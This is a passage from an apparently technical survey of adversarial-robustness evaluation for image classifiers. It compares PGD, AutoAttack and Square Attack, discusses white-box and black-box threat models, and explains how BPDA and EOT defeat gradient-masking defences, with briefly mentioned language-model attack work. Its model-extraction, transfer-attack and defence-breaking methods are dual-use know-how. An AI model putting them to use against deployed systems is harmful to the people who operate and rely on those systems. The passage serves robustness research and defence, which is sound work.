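| All four (AutoAttack) | 44.04 | 40.22 | 88.50 |

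Mądry's released CIFAR-10 network lost three points of accuracy under AutoAttack, but stronger PGD accounts for most of that drop. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five starts reduced accuracy to 44.83%, and AutoAttack caused only about 80 more errors in 10,000 images. By 2021, the three best attacks on this network's leaderboard entry were within 0.07 points of each other. Croce and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on results from this network, because researchers test new attacks on it so often that some may be overfitted to it.

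Many other published figures dropped more when retested. Across 49 deterministic networks, which make no random choices when they run, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers on all but one. On that network it measured 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used a PGD variant with 180 starts of 200 steps each. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points on 13 of the 49 networks and by more than 30 on 8. These drops are not all evidence against PGD, because some of the original evaluations may have used weak settings or other attacks. A better test of the conjecture is the gap between well-tuned PGD and the full set of attacks on the same network. For Atzmon's network, that gap was 39 points when PGD used cross-entropy but almost zero when it used the margin loss.

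### An attack without gradients

The results on Mądry's MNIST network are harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because changing the loss didn't help. Auto-PGD left 90.57% accuracy with either loss, while Square Attack left 88.56% without using gradients. Part of this difference comes from the number of attempts, since Auto-PGD had only one start in the cross-entropy test. Five starts lowered the accuracy to 89.40%. But Mądry's own 50-start PGD evaluation computed 5,000 gradients per digit and still left 89.62%. Square Attack caused about 100 more errors than that in 10,000 digits, with at most 5,000 queries per digit. Each query takes less computation than a PGD step because it needs no backward pass.

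Mądry and colleagues had expected the robustness guarantee to be even stronger against attackers who can't see gradients. Square Attack doesn't strictly contradict their conjecture that PGD is the strongest gradient-based attack, because it doesn't use gradients. But that doesn't justify using PGD as a stand-in for a white-box attacker, who can also choose attacks that don't use gradients.

Square Attack is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, where it left Mądry's network with 53.10% accuracy. When it beats them there, the network's gradients are suspect. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack display a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. They based the warning on a defence whose gradients are unreliable by design. AutoAttack had left the defended network with 18.50% accuracy, and running Square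 Attack with 30 starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

### Numerical error and cheaper attacks

More recent work has mostly kept PGD's loop and changed the loss. To address the rounding problem, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied how far to scale the logits before computing cross-entropy. If c is the scaling factor and p₁ is the largest probability after scaling, the most useful part of the gradient is proportional to c(1 − p₁). This product is small when c is very small, and also when c is very large, because p₁ is then almost 1. Rounding distorts the gradient least at the value of c that maximizes the product, and their attack recalculates that value at every step because the logits change.

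With 100 steps, their attack reduced the accuracy of Atzmon's network to 40.12%, compared with 79.12% for cross-entropy without scaling. On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks they tested, it reduced accuracy by about 2 or 3 points more than cross-entropy did and came within half a point of AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller numerical errors. That is convincing for Atzmon's network, where the gradients vanish, but less so for the others. Scaling the logits also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which could help even if the arithmetic were exact, and their experiments don't separate the two effects. *RobustBench* reports that most of the ℓ∞-robust models on its leaderboard were underconfident, which is a reason to doubt that vanishing gradients are common in these networks.

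In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use as their loss the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for an untargeted attack and for one aimed at the strongest wrong class. Their full attack first either raises the wrong class's probability or lowers the correct one's, then switches to the difference. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks tested and took about 3% of AutoAttack's time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD produced lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every network, in about a quarter of AutoAttack's time.

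Liu and colleagues also attack in stages. Their method first lowers the correct class's probability, then suppresses the lower-ranked classes so that the strongest wrong class gains probability. They report that it outperforms earlier gradient-based attacks for the computation it uses.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation PGD needs. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately, and proposes stopping a run when it returns to an image it has already visited. PGD with a constant step size makes no random choices after its starting point, so a run that revisits an image would only repeat the same steps, and stopping it there does not change the result.

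### How far the conjecture holds

Xie and colleagues measured how much plain PGD overestimates the robust accuracy of strong, adversarially trained networks. They compared 100-step PGD using cross-entropy loss with AutoAttack on leading *RobustBench* entries for three datasets.

| Dataset | Networks | Extra accuracy left by PGD, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.2 to 3.0, with one at 6.9 |
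| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 3.2 to 5.5 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 2.0 to 3.6, with one at 9.2 |

A better loss closes most of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The top-ranked network's accuracy was 73.98% under PGD with cross-entropy, 71.76% under PGD with Xie's probability difference, and 71.10% under AutoAttack. Xie and colleagues also combined 17 attacks, which lowered accuracy less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's result on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Many of those attacks share PGD's basic loop, so they could miss the same adversarial examples, but the set also includes FAB, which works differently. The small gain from combining so many attacks is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would lower accuracy little further on these networks.

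For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the conjecture is close to correct, provided that PGD uses a well-chosen loss. One exception is a network by Ding and colleagues (2020), whose training adapts the perturbation budget to each image. It kept about 50% accuracy against PGD with either cross-entropy or the margin loss, but aiming Auto-PGD at each wrong class in turn lowered its accuracy to 41.74%.

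The conjecture is much less reliable elsewhere. On MNIST, networks kept up to 3.7 percentage points more accuracy under even Yu's improved loss than under AutoAttack, and the strongest single attack on Mądry's network doesn't use gradients. On defences that distort or hide their gradients, PGD can overstate robustness by tens of points. High accuracy under PGD could mean either that the network is robust or that PGD has failed, so an evaluator can't assume that PGD is reliable on a new defence.

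## Why evaluations give the attacker the model's gradients

PGD needs the input gradient, and computing it exactly takes the model's weights, which many real attackers don't have. Researchers usually give the simulated attacker the weights anyway, for four reasons. A defence shouldn't depend on a secret design, and an attacker with the weights can do whatever an attacker without them can. Gradients also reduce the computation needed to find errors, and the worst-case error is worth knowing even if nobody is attacking. All four reasons have limits, and some security researchers think the assumption is too far from practice.

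### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and argue that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker has only black-box access. They see no justification for testing against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner once used this kind of attacker to show that some defences failed even under the weaker test. They now ask other researchers not to cite that work to justify using it.

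Kerckhoffs's principle makes the design public but allows a secret key, and a defender could argue that the weights are the key. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, which studies classifiers that detect internet domain names generated by malware, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) assume, on the basis of the principle, that the attacker has every weight. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) describe a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the weights. They consider tests against this attacker consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle too, though they also recommend white-box tests. The principle therefore requires white-box testing only if keeping the weights secret gives little protection,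 which depends on what an attacker can do without them.

### Attacking a model without its weights

An attacker who can't see the weights has four main options:

- **Transfer.** Adversarial examples computed on a substitute model often fool the target even when the two models have different architectures and training data. Ge and colleagues strengthen the attack by looking for images that fool several substitutes at once, then discarding those that fail on further substitutes held back as a check.
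- **Score queries.** If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can change a pixel value slightly, query again and see how the loss moves. Enough of these measurements give an estimate of the gradient. Square Attack uses the same scores without estimating a gradient.
- **Label queries.** If the target returns only the winning class, the attacker can start from an image that the target already gets wrong and move it towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the error. Carlini and colleagues say that one such method, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.
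- **Model extraction.** The attacker uses the target's answers to label a collection of images, trains a substitute on them, and runs PGD on the substitute. Extraction has a literature of its own, including *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), on how to design and evaluate these attacks.

Mądry and colleagues compared white-box and transfer attacks on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255.

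| Where the attacker computed the perturbation | Attack | Steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 87.3% |
| The network itself | PGD | 20 | 45.8% |
| The network itself | PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| An independently trained copy | PGD | 7 | 64.2% |
| An independently trained copy | FGSM | 1 | 67.0% |
| An independently trained copy | PGD, margin loss | 30 | 78.7% |
| A copy without adversarial training | PGD | 7 | 86.0% |

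The strongest white-box attack left 45.8% accuracy and the strongest transfer attack left 64.2%, a gap of 18.4 points. Part of that gap comes from a difference in the number of steps, since it falls to 14.2 points when both attacks take seven.

Hiding the weights made some adversarial examples harder to find but didn't remove any, since the network and the norm ball are the same in every row. The best transfer attack failed on at least 1,840 of the 10,000 test images even though white-box PGD found adversarial examples for them.

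The 64.2% figure also doesn't apply to every black-box attacker. The choice of substitute made a large difference. PGD on a copy without adversarial training lowered the target's accuracy by only 1.3 points. An attacker who can query the target for scores does better than any of these transfer attacks. Square Attack left the released version of the network with 53.10% accuracy, about nine points more than AutoAttack did. With enough queries, an outsider can make up much of the difference between a transfer attack and a white-box one.

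### Whether weights can serve as a key

Carlini and colleagues give two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A model's weights do badly on both tests, unlike an encryption key, which passes them.

Replacing the weights takes another training run, and the old weights remain useful to an attacker afterwards. Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of their adversarially trained network from different random weights, and adversarial examples computed on the copy lowered the original's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%. An attacker holding leaked weights would be in much the same position after the owner retrained the network. Without adversarial training, retraining gives no protection. When Mądry and colleagues trained two ordinary networks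 of the same architecture, PGD examples from one left the other with 0.0% accuracy.

Using a model also leaks information about its weights, because every answer reveals something about how it classifies. The attacker only needs to train a substitute that makes similar errors, not recover the exact weights. If the model runs on the user's own device, an attacker may be able to read the weights directly. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) warn in *PubDef* that attackers can reverse-engineer deployed models, and cite a 2016 case study of Google's filter for phishing pages.

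Some researchers have added a secret key instead. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, use one to scramble or encrypt the pixel values within small blocks of each image, then train the network on the results. Their attacker has the weights and the algorithm but not the key. On CIFAR-10, their best version correctly classified 92.30% of unmodified images, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network, and 91.48% under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

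AprilPyone and Kiya got that 91.48% by running PGD with the wrong key, so it is not comparable with Mądry's 45.8%. It measures how much protection the key gives while it stays secret. They also report high accuracy against attackers who try to estimate the key, but under their threat model the attacker can't see any output produced with the correct key. In Carlini's extraction test, the attacker can query the model for those outputs. AprilPyone and Kiya suggest using their defence in self-driving cars, where an owner could show the car pictures and watch how it responds. Replacing the key means retraining the network, so the key is only a little easier to replace than the weights.

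Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, use a key to detect adversarial examples. They train a network to keep some of its internal values within chosen limits on normal inputs, and raise an alarm when an input breaks a limit. These limits are the key, and a manufacturer can choose different ones for different products. In tests of three keys on an MNIST network, the defence detected between 94% and 98% of FGSM examples but at most 12% of those from DeepFool, an iterative gradient-based attack, so changing the key does little to stop DeepFool. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that iterative attacks can break the defence, which they designed to stop large-scale attacks that need little computation.

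Some defences make fresh random choices on every run, and these are a better secret than the weights. A company can still sensibly keep its weights private, but an evaluator who assumes the attacker doesn't have them is measuring the company's security along with the model's robustness.

### An attacker with the weights can ignore them

Someone who has the weights can run a private copy of the model, send it unlimited queries and never compute a gradient. Every query attack is therefore open to a white-box attacker. If B is the set of attacks available with black-box access, W is the set available with white-box access, and both have the same budget, then B is contained in W and

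lowest accuracy over all attacks in W ≤ lowest accuracy over all attacks in B

A network that withstands the best white-box attack will also withstand the best black-box attack. The reverse doesn't follow.

Ge and colleagues point out that B isn't always strictly contained in W, because a white-box attacker may not know the distribution of the training data, which a translucent-box attacker could use to train a substitute. The inequality still holds for the best possible attacks, because any adversarial example that a transfer attack finds is an image in the norm ball, and an attacker with the weights and unlimited time could check every image there.

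Evaluators have limited time, and the inequality doesn't determine how a single attack from W compares with one from B. An attack with less information can lower accuracy further. On Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, 20 steps of PGD on the network itself left 3.5% accuracy, while seven steps on an independently trained copy left 0.0%. Square Attack also lowered accuracy more than PGD did on their MNIST network. A single PGD run can therefore miss errors that a black-box attacker would find.

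AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack is one check for this. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking individual images as well as averages, and working out why the gradient-based attack failed on any image where only a gradient-free attack succeeded. A proper white-box evaluation therefore includes black-box attacks, and PGD results alone don't support a claim about black-box attackers.

### Gradients make the search cheap

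For a small colour image, one backward pass gives all 3,072 derivatives. An attacker who sees only scores could estimate the same gradient by changing each value in turn, but this takes 3,073 queries, including one for the starting image, so 100 steps would take 307,300. Changing many values at once in random directions takes fewer queries, but still far more than the white-box attack needs gradients. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. For 10,000 test images, that is 1 to 10 million gradients for the white-box attack, or more than a billion queries for the black-box one.

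Some searches would work without the gradient, which only speeds them up. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of the input to change, then tries many candidates. To answer the objection that real attackers don't use gradients, it considers an attacker who runs a similar search but picks the candidates at random.

Saving the evaluator money doesn't make the simulated attacker realistic, but gradients also help make up for the evaluator's limited time. They bring the test closer to the "infinitely thorough" adversary that Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to imagine, who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best attack. An evaluator has to finish in weeks, while real attackers can keep trying for as long as the system is in use, including with methods invented after the test. Their job may also be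 easier, because they may need only one image that works, while an evaluator has to test thousands.

White-box access saves effort only when the gradients are informative. Text changes in whole words or characters, so small gradient steps don't correspond to valid inputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated attacks on language models still do worse than attacks people write by hand. White-box access gives the evaluator much less of an advantage with language models than with images.

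### Worst-case error without an attacker

Carlini and colleagues also defend adversarial testing for systems that nobody is trying to fool. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, so its result will almost certainly be the same as for a system that never fails. An attack searches for the failure directly. If a strong attack can't find one, random variation within the same limits is unlikely to cause one. They argue that adversarial tests also have scientific value, because they reveal a difference between networks and people that clean accuracy hides. Networks that match people on ordinary images can be reduced to guessing by changes that people barely notice.

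To measure robustness, an evaluator wants the attack that comes closest to the true worst case, whether or not anyone could carry it out in practice. Schwinn and colleagues say white-box testing became standard mainly because it allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement.

The argument is much weaker when the attack succeeds. Adversarial examples may occupy so little of the norm ball that random noise would almost never produce one. Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with noisy digits showed that random changes can do much less damage than chosen ones. A robust accuracy of 0% is therefore weak evidence of how often a system will fail in ordinary use. An evaluator who wants to estimate that should sample the conditions in which the system will operate, which doesn't require gradients.

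### The case that white-box attackers are unrealistic

Many companies keep their weights on their own servers, limit how often users can query them and return only a decision. An outsider can't compute the model's gradients and may not know what kind of model is running, or whether there is one. Carlini (2021) made this point about malware detection, writing that research on real systems would have to deal with almost no query access, unknown features, an unknown model, and attackers for whom norm balls don't matter.

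The most direct evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

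Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, in which a model is one part of a larger system. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Later layers mix machine learning with other methods, and the system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer gets little feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a black-box phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the field.

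Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders should spend their money on the most likely attacks. They conclude that practitioners have given adversarial defences low priority because real attackers get by with simple tactics. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave an attack or defence cost in money. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews reported real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously.

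White-box defences also tend to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so a company may make its product worse for every user to stop an attack that nobody attempts. Drichel and colleagues found an exception, in which adversarial training improved their classifier's detection of malicious domains. For image classifiers, though, the loss of accuracy is often the main reason not to deploy a defence.

The evidence on what attackers do is weaker than the argument about cost. A successful attacker has no reason to report the incident, and a finished adversarial example doesn't reveal how someone computed it. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector was unsure about, so the sample left out any phishing page it had confidently classified as legitimate. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their explanation also holds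 only while simple tricks work. If defenders stop those, more expensive methods become more attractive.

### A generous threat model with weak attacks

Some researchers assume white-box access even though they consider it unrealistic. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) study systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions. They call white-box access to these systems "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query them, but they reason that a model that withstands such a powerful attacker should do even better against a realistic one.

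They tested about 2,200 configurations and recommend a network with one hidden layer, around 30 input features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. At their largest budget, attacks succeeded against this network less than 30% of the time. Success rates against two deeper, adversarially trained ReLU networks went above 50% and 60%.

Their reasoning is valid only if the attack makes good use of the access. elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is nearly identical to PGD, but no gradient-free attack. They also attribute some of the network's robustness to gradient masking, in which an attack that follows the model's gradients misses adversarial examples that exist. If they are right, an attacker who ignored the gradients might succeed more often than their tests suggest.

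### A defence for models with secret weights

Sitawarin and colleagues build a defence around the objection that white-box access is unrealistic. They assume an attacker who can use public models for transfer attacks but can't train a model or send the target many queries. They leave out other attacks because they expect a company to stop those by other means, such as rate limits and monitoring.

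Their defence, PubDef, trains a network on PGD examples computed against a few public models. For CIFAR-10 it uses four: one trained normally and one each trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and ordinary image corruption. These examples don't depend on the network in training, so the defender can compute them in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the network against 264 transfer attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models with 11 attack methods. They compared it with the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture on *RobustBench*.

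| CIFAR-10 test | PubDef | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 96.1% | 85.3% |
| Strongest of the 264 transfer attacks | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 8.8% | 67.3% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries, with random noise as an extra defence | 79.8% | 78.9% |

PubDef is much better than adversarial training against the attacks it was built for, and it loses almost no clean accuracy. Only four of the 264 attacks resembled its training examples in both source model and method, and the other 260 lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more than those four did. To resist query-based attacks, PubDef needs added random noise, which reduces its clean accuracy to 88.9%. Adversarial training with the same noise reaches 85.0%, so PubDef loses most of its advantage on unmodified images.

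White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so a company using it would lose all protection against a competent attacker as soon as the weights leaked. Sitawarin and colleagues say that the defence suits only models whose weights can stay secret, and that a well-funded attacker could probably get around it by training a private substitute. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. PubDef is a good example of such a defence, provided that any claim that it is robust names the attacker.

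### When the weights are public

When a model's weights are openly released, attackers actually have white-box access. Sitawarin and colleagues collected their 24 substitute models from public repositories. If a company deploys one of those models unchanged, any attacker can compute its exact gradients, and neither rate limits nor monitoring can stop someone from running PGD on a private copy.

After releasing an open model, the developer can publish a better version but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. Anyone still using the old version remains exposed to attacks invented later, so a test of an open model has to anticipate those attacks as well as today's. The situation is similar for models inside phones, cars and other products once someone extracts the weights.

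A white-box attack can still be unrealistic when the model's weights are public. The system may run private filters before and after the model, so that the attacker can compute the model's gradient but not the whole system's. The attacker may also be unable to set each pixel value exactly, for instance if the system takes its own photographs. These limits concern what the attacker can change and what it knows about the rest of the system, so they don't justify withholding the model's gradients from the evaluator.

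### Which claims need white-box testing

The right test depends on the claim. Carlini and colleagues would accept a very different test for a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model than for the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system.

| Claim | White-box test needed? | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network has few adversarial examples in the norm ball | Yes | Strong gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, or a proof |
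| A new training method makes networks more robust | Yes | The same attacks on networks trained with and without it |
| A model with public weights resists attack | Yes | Attacks designed for that model and its defence |
| A hosted model resists transfer from public models | No | Transfer attacks from many strong substitutes |
| A hosted model resists its own users | No | Score or label queries up to the stated limit, and extraction |
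| The system rarely fails in ordinary conditions | No | Random samples of those conditions |
| A defence is worth its cost | No | Data on real attacks, losses and the cost of errors |

A company that skips the white-box test for a hosted model has to state that it is relying instead on the weights staying secret and on limits to how many queries one person can send and what the model returns. It also has to enforce the query limit across accounts, because an attacker with 100 accounts, each limited to 1,000 queries, can send 100,000 queries.

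## Defences that break the gradient and attacks adapted to them

An attacker with white-box access can compute an input gradient, but the gradient may be useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point. Adversarial examples still exist, because a larger change to the pixels can change their rounded values and the predicted class.

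This is an example of gradient masking. Some networks learn in training to have gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, whether or not the designers intended it. They describe three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and so can numerical errors in operations that do have a derivative.
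- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices on each run. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the runs together. If each of 200 runs halves the gradient, the result is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

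### Getting a useful gradient back

Many of these defences process the image first and then pass it to an ordinary classifier. If g is the processing step and f is the classifier, the defended model is f(g(x)). When g has no useful derivative, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real g, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves like g. Most processing steps are meant to leave the image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, which gives

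∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The earlier two-value "image" shows why this works. The model's score was 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, the original image was (0.5, 0.2) and the budget was 0.15. With the rounding defence, the exact gradient is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point, where the score is 0.3. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass, so it recovers the signs of the loss gradient, (−1, +1), and takes the same two steps as before, to (0.35, 0.35). Both values are already multiples of 0.05, so rounding does not change them and the score is −0.15, the same as without the defence.

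BPDA should use its differentiable stand-in only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on both passes made the attack far weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Because each step is slightly inaccurate, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

An attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) against random defences, raising the average loss over the defence's random choices instead of the loss for one draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker runs the defence k times and averages the k gradients, which takes k times as much computation. Suppose a pixel's true derivative is 1 and the defence adds normally distributed noise to it with a standard deviation of 2. A single draw has the wrong sign about 31% of the time, compared with about 6% for an average of 10 draws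 and less than 1% for an average of 25.

The third remedy, a change of variables, is for defences where g is a long search, such as those that replace the input with the most similar image a generative model can produce. The attacker looks for a function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)). Here h can be the generative model itself. The attacker doesn't have to differentiate the defence's search, but must still keep h(z) within the perturbation budget of the original image.

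### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence came with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the threat model specified in each paper.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Obstacle | Accuracy left |
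|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | 9% |
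| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | Vanishing | 55% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | None | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wrote an attack for these discrete inputs that left the network with 50% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. They also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. Athalye and colleagues think this is because the network had adapted to the weak attack it was trained on.

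The resizing defence scales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and then pads it to 331 at a random position, which allows 12,528 different outcomes. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. EOT samples only some of these outcomes at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Accuracy was still 0.0% when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten.

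Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. Using a change of variables, they found images that the classifier would get wrong and that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. But the real defence searches imperfectly and changed those images anyway, so they used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. The attack failed the other 55% of the time because of the imperfect search rather than the principle behind the defence, so those failures give little reason to trust the defence against a better attack.

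Local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic that compares an input with its neighbours, is an odd member of the list because the paper proposed it as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. It missed adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know there was a detector.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce either one's claimed accuracy. The cascade version had 15% accuracy at half of Mądry's perturbation budget, while Mądry's network kept more than 70% at that same smaller budget. The case study is good evidence that PGD-based adversarial training gave real robustness at a time when most published alternatives did not.

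### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time.
4. Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the norm ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
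5. A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. In its original evaluation, the defence had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network.

Each sign shows that some attack is failing, so an evaluator who sees one should not trust the accuracy figure. The absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the figure is right, because the checks mostly compare one attack with another, and a defence that weakens every attack can leave their ranking unchanged. For example, random noise inside a network can make both FGSM and PGD less effective while PGD remains stronger and both still improve with a larger budget.

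Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that parametric noise injection is a defence of this kind. It adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD from five starts. Their EOT attack averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise at each step.

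| Network and attack | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, PGD | 65.44% | 50.94% |
| Noise, PGD | 70.26% | 60.60% |
| Noise, PGD with EOT | 62.70% | 44.50% |

At the larger budget, an apparent gain of almost ten points became a loss of more than six. The other versions of the noise that Popovic and colleagues tested also fell below the baseline under this attack. They relied on the designers' checks instead of repeating all five on their own networks, which leaves a small gap in the argument. Still, the effect of EOT is large enough that the noise clearly isn't providing the robustness that PGD seemed to measure. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist and warn that even the longer checklist may miss some cases.

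Researchers still use the signs as supporting evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence doesn't obfuscate gradients, partly on the grounds that attacks get stronger with more steps and Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based attacks. These checks are worthwhile, but the noise defence passed the same kind of test.

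### What the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who has the weights of a classifier f but doesn't know that a defence g processes each image first will compute the gradient of f(x) instead of f(g(x)), and g may erase the resulting perturbation. A white-box evaluation therefore has to give the attacker access to the defence as well as the classifier.

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and staying within the threat model. Running PGD with the correct weights doesn't meet this standard if PGD is a bad fit for the defence. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set. If the designers change the defence in response to an attack, they need to test the new version with a new attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the same standard to defences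 for language models.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, measured how much the attacker's knowledge and method matter. They studied purification, which processes an image to remove any adversarial perturbation before the image is passed to an ordinary classifier. Their defences compress and then decompress the image, on the theory that compression will discard the perturbation. Some use JPEG, and others use neural networks trained for compression. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps.

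| | Hyperprior | JPEG | HiFiC | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 78.73% | 70.30% | 61.53% | 61.72% |
| PGD, attacker unaware of the defence | 48.76% | 65.68% | 59.52% | 59.80% |
| BPDA, input unchanged on the backward pass | 10.94% | 18.70% | 44.65% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, trained imitation on the backward pass | 0.98% | 5.19% | 24.04% | 47.62% |
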